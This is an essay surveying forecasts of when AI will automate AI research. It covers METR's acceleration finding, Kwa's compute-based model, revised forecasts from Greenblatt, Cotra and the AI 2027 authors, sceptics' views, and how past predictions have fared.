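In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. The chance of this happening by then was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the August model. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

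The group's simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. When it kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. Selecting runs this way is a good method if the model is right and the world has taken one of its less likely paths. But if the 1.7 figure was a surprise because the model is wrong, its fastest runs are no better a guide than the others. The group has started looking for errors in the model but has not reached firm conclusions. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, because METR's estimates covered a wide range.

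### A simpler model

Kwa's model, from February 2026, has eight adjustable numbers instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its main equation describes how fast software efficiency *S* improves:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human attention when AI can do half of all tasks, and a hundred times as much when it can do 99%. The exponents allow for diminishing returns.

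The share *f* follows an S-curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows. If the curve's steepness is near the middle of Kwa's range, raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes 20 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes about a million times as much. Kwa assumed that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, with software efficiency improving fivefold and compute growing 2.6-fold. At that constant rate, starting from January 2026, *f* would take 5.4 years to go from 50% to 99%, reaching it in mid-2031, or 6.7 years from 25%, reaching it in autumn 2032. The full model also includes automation speeding up research and compute growing more slowly after 2029, and its median date for 99% is in 2032.

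Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, describes its inputs as educated guesses and says it probably cannot be tested on past data, because AI did little research before 2025. After trying variations, he became convinced that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress is deliberately slowed or "hits a wall". He means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and developers find neither a better design nor anything new to spend resources on. In the model, *f* always approaches 100%, so it also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all of the work.

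### Greenblatt, Cotra and others who moved

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered it to 15% after GPT-5 came out that August. By spring 2026 he had raised it to about 26%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

Agents' success on very large projects that are easy to check automatically was a main reason for the increase. Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, although the code quality was low. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. But he found that agents' judgement was poor in many areas and was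 improving much more slowly than their other skills. His median forecast for parity in AI research was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030.

Cotra also argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that long projects might be easier for agents than their length implies, because most year-long software projects consist of jobs that take a few weeks each and can be shared among a team. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, dividing a project into pieces and keeping detailed records for the others. Steve Newman's argument that engineers learn across a project suggests the opposite, and Cotra partly agrees with it. She doubts that dividing up projects this way will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

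By November, Cotra considered METR's assessment of Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, despite his doubts about AI learning on the job.

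### What the sceptics predict

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. Their argument for slow deployment holds even if models keep improving. It doesn't imply a deployment plateau, since the share of work done without people could keep rising a little every year.

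Results from companies support them so far, because the amount of finished work has increased much less than the amount of code. But the company that He and colleagues studied quickly gave much of its code review to AI, so an organisation that wants to change can do so fast.

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents, because they still lacked abilities such as lasting memory. If agents remained below human level at the whole job of software engineering for ten years, that would count as a capability plateau, even if they improved steadily. But in January 2026 he reported that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself, with autocomplete, to having agents write about 80% of it. This rapid change is compatible with his forecast because writing code is only part of an engineer's job.

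Other researchers believe that language models lack something essential. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, by five to ten years. Voss also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

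If these researchers are right, agents should plateau unless someone invents a different method. But the survey did not ask about software, and "current approaches" have changed since. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which developers had barely begun to scale up when Chollet made his remark.

Survey forecasts also vary widely depending on the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers are much more doubtful when asked about occupations.

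Tadepalli (2026) responded directly to the November forecasts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had written an explanation of METR's assessment that largely endorsed it, but later became less comfortable with that position. He thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to expertise in every field may require data from those other fields, which takes time to collect. Ordinary software engineering falls between the two, because AI companies have plenty of data about code but little about how a particular shop handles refunds.

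### How the forecasts have fared

Several forecasts about tests have come due, or nearly so. Among them is one from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research during 2027:

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | April 2025 | About 75% in August 2025 |
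| ryan_greenblatt: horizons double every 170 days, which implies about 15 hours by late November 2026 | August 2025 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | About 50 hours if the trend holds |

Cotra withdrew her January forecast within seven weeks, after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. She had given too little weight to the faster recent trend, but her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so the outcome was still within her range, near the top. Her March guess now looks too high by a factor of two, and she may have relied too much on a single model in making it. METR's estimates are imprecise enough that the guess could still prove right.

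Greenblatt took GPT-5 as a sign of fairly steady progress and expected two-week horizons around the start of 2028. At the current pace, they will arrive in early 2027. He later also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress this year, judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The AI 2027 forecast put SWE-bench gains about five months too early, judging by how fast scores were rising that spring. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September.

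In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared many measures with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their group later raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from new data, but the group had also removed old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

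The average masked a large gap between AI's results on tests and its effect on work. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. Benchmarks and data centre construction had raised the average considerably. A respondent noted that AI companies' revenue had since passed the level in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Going from far behind to well ahead in nine months would require an extraordinary jump, so at least one of the two speed-up estimates is probably far off.

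The *AI 2027* forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but their medians were somewhat later, so its absence at the end of 2027 will not alone refute them. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 at the beginning of 2026 and mid-2028 by April. In October, Voss was still reporting a median of 2034 for AGI that Kokotajlo had given in January. A month later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Forecasts that change this often are useful mainly for their reasons, and any quoted date should include when the forecast was made.

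### Failed announcements of a plateau

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the method behind language models, was hitting a wall. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. The reports were partly right about larger training runs, but reinforcement learning soon produced faster progress. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some commentators again concluded that progress was levelling off. The best time horizon has since grown from a little over two hours to about 40 hours.

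Three failures should lower confidence in the next such announcement. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events with a short record, gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures, or 20% after three. The rule assumes that the attempts are alike, but a forecast based on the supply of chips and power is quite different from one based on a disappointing model.

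The failures are also little evidence about whether there is a ceiling far above what AI could do at the time, because early growth looks much the same with or without one. Even if such a ceiling exists, Marcus would have been just as wrong in 2022, and someone who announced a plateau in 2027 could still be right.

### Promises about work

Leaders of AI companies have made bolder forecasts that concern work more directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *The Wire* (2026), part of AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks dated claims about AI, lists this among the promises for 2025. The forecast did not come true for the software industry as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Many companies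 began using agents, but Chen and Stratton found little change in how many tasks companies finished.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and explained why he expected it to fail. The deadline is now close, and METR judged in September that Anthropic's strongest model probably could not fully automate AI research.

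Even a correct forecast about code can be a poor guide to jobs. Amodei's forecast came closest to being true at Anthropic, but one researcher there thought hiring was probably the main reason for the company's faster progress.
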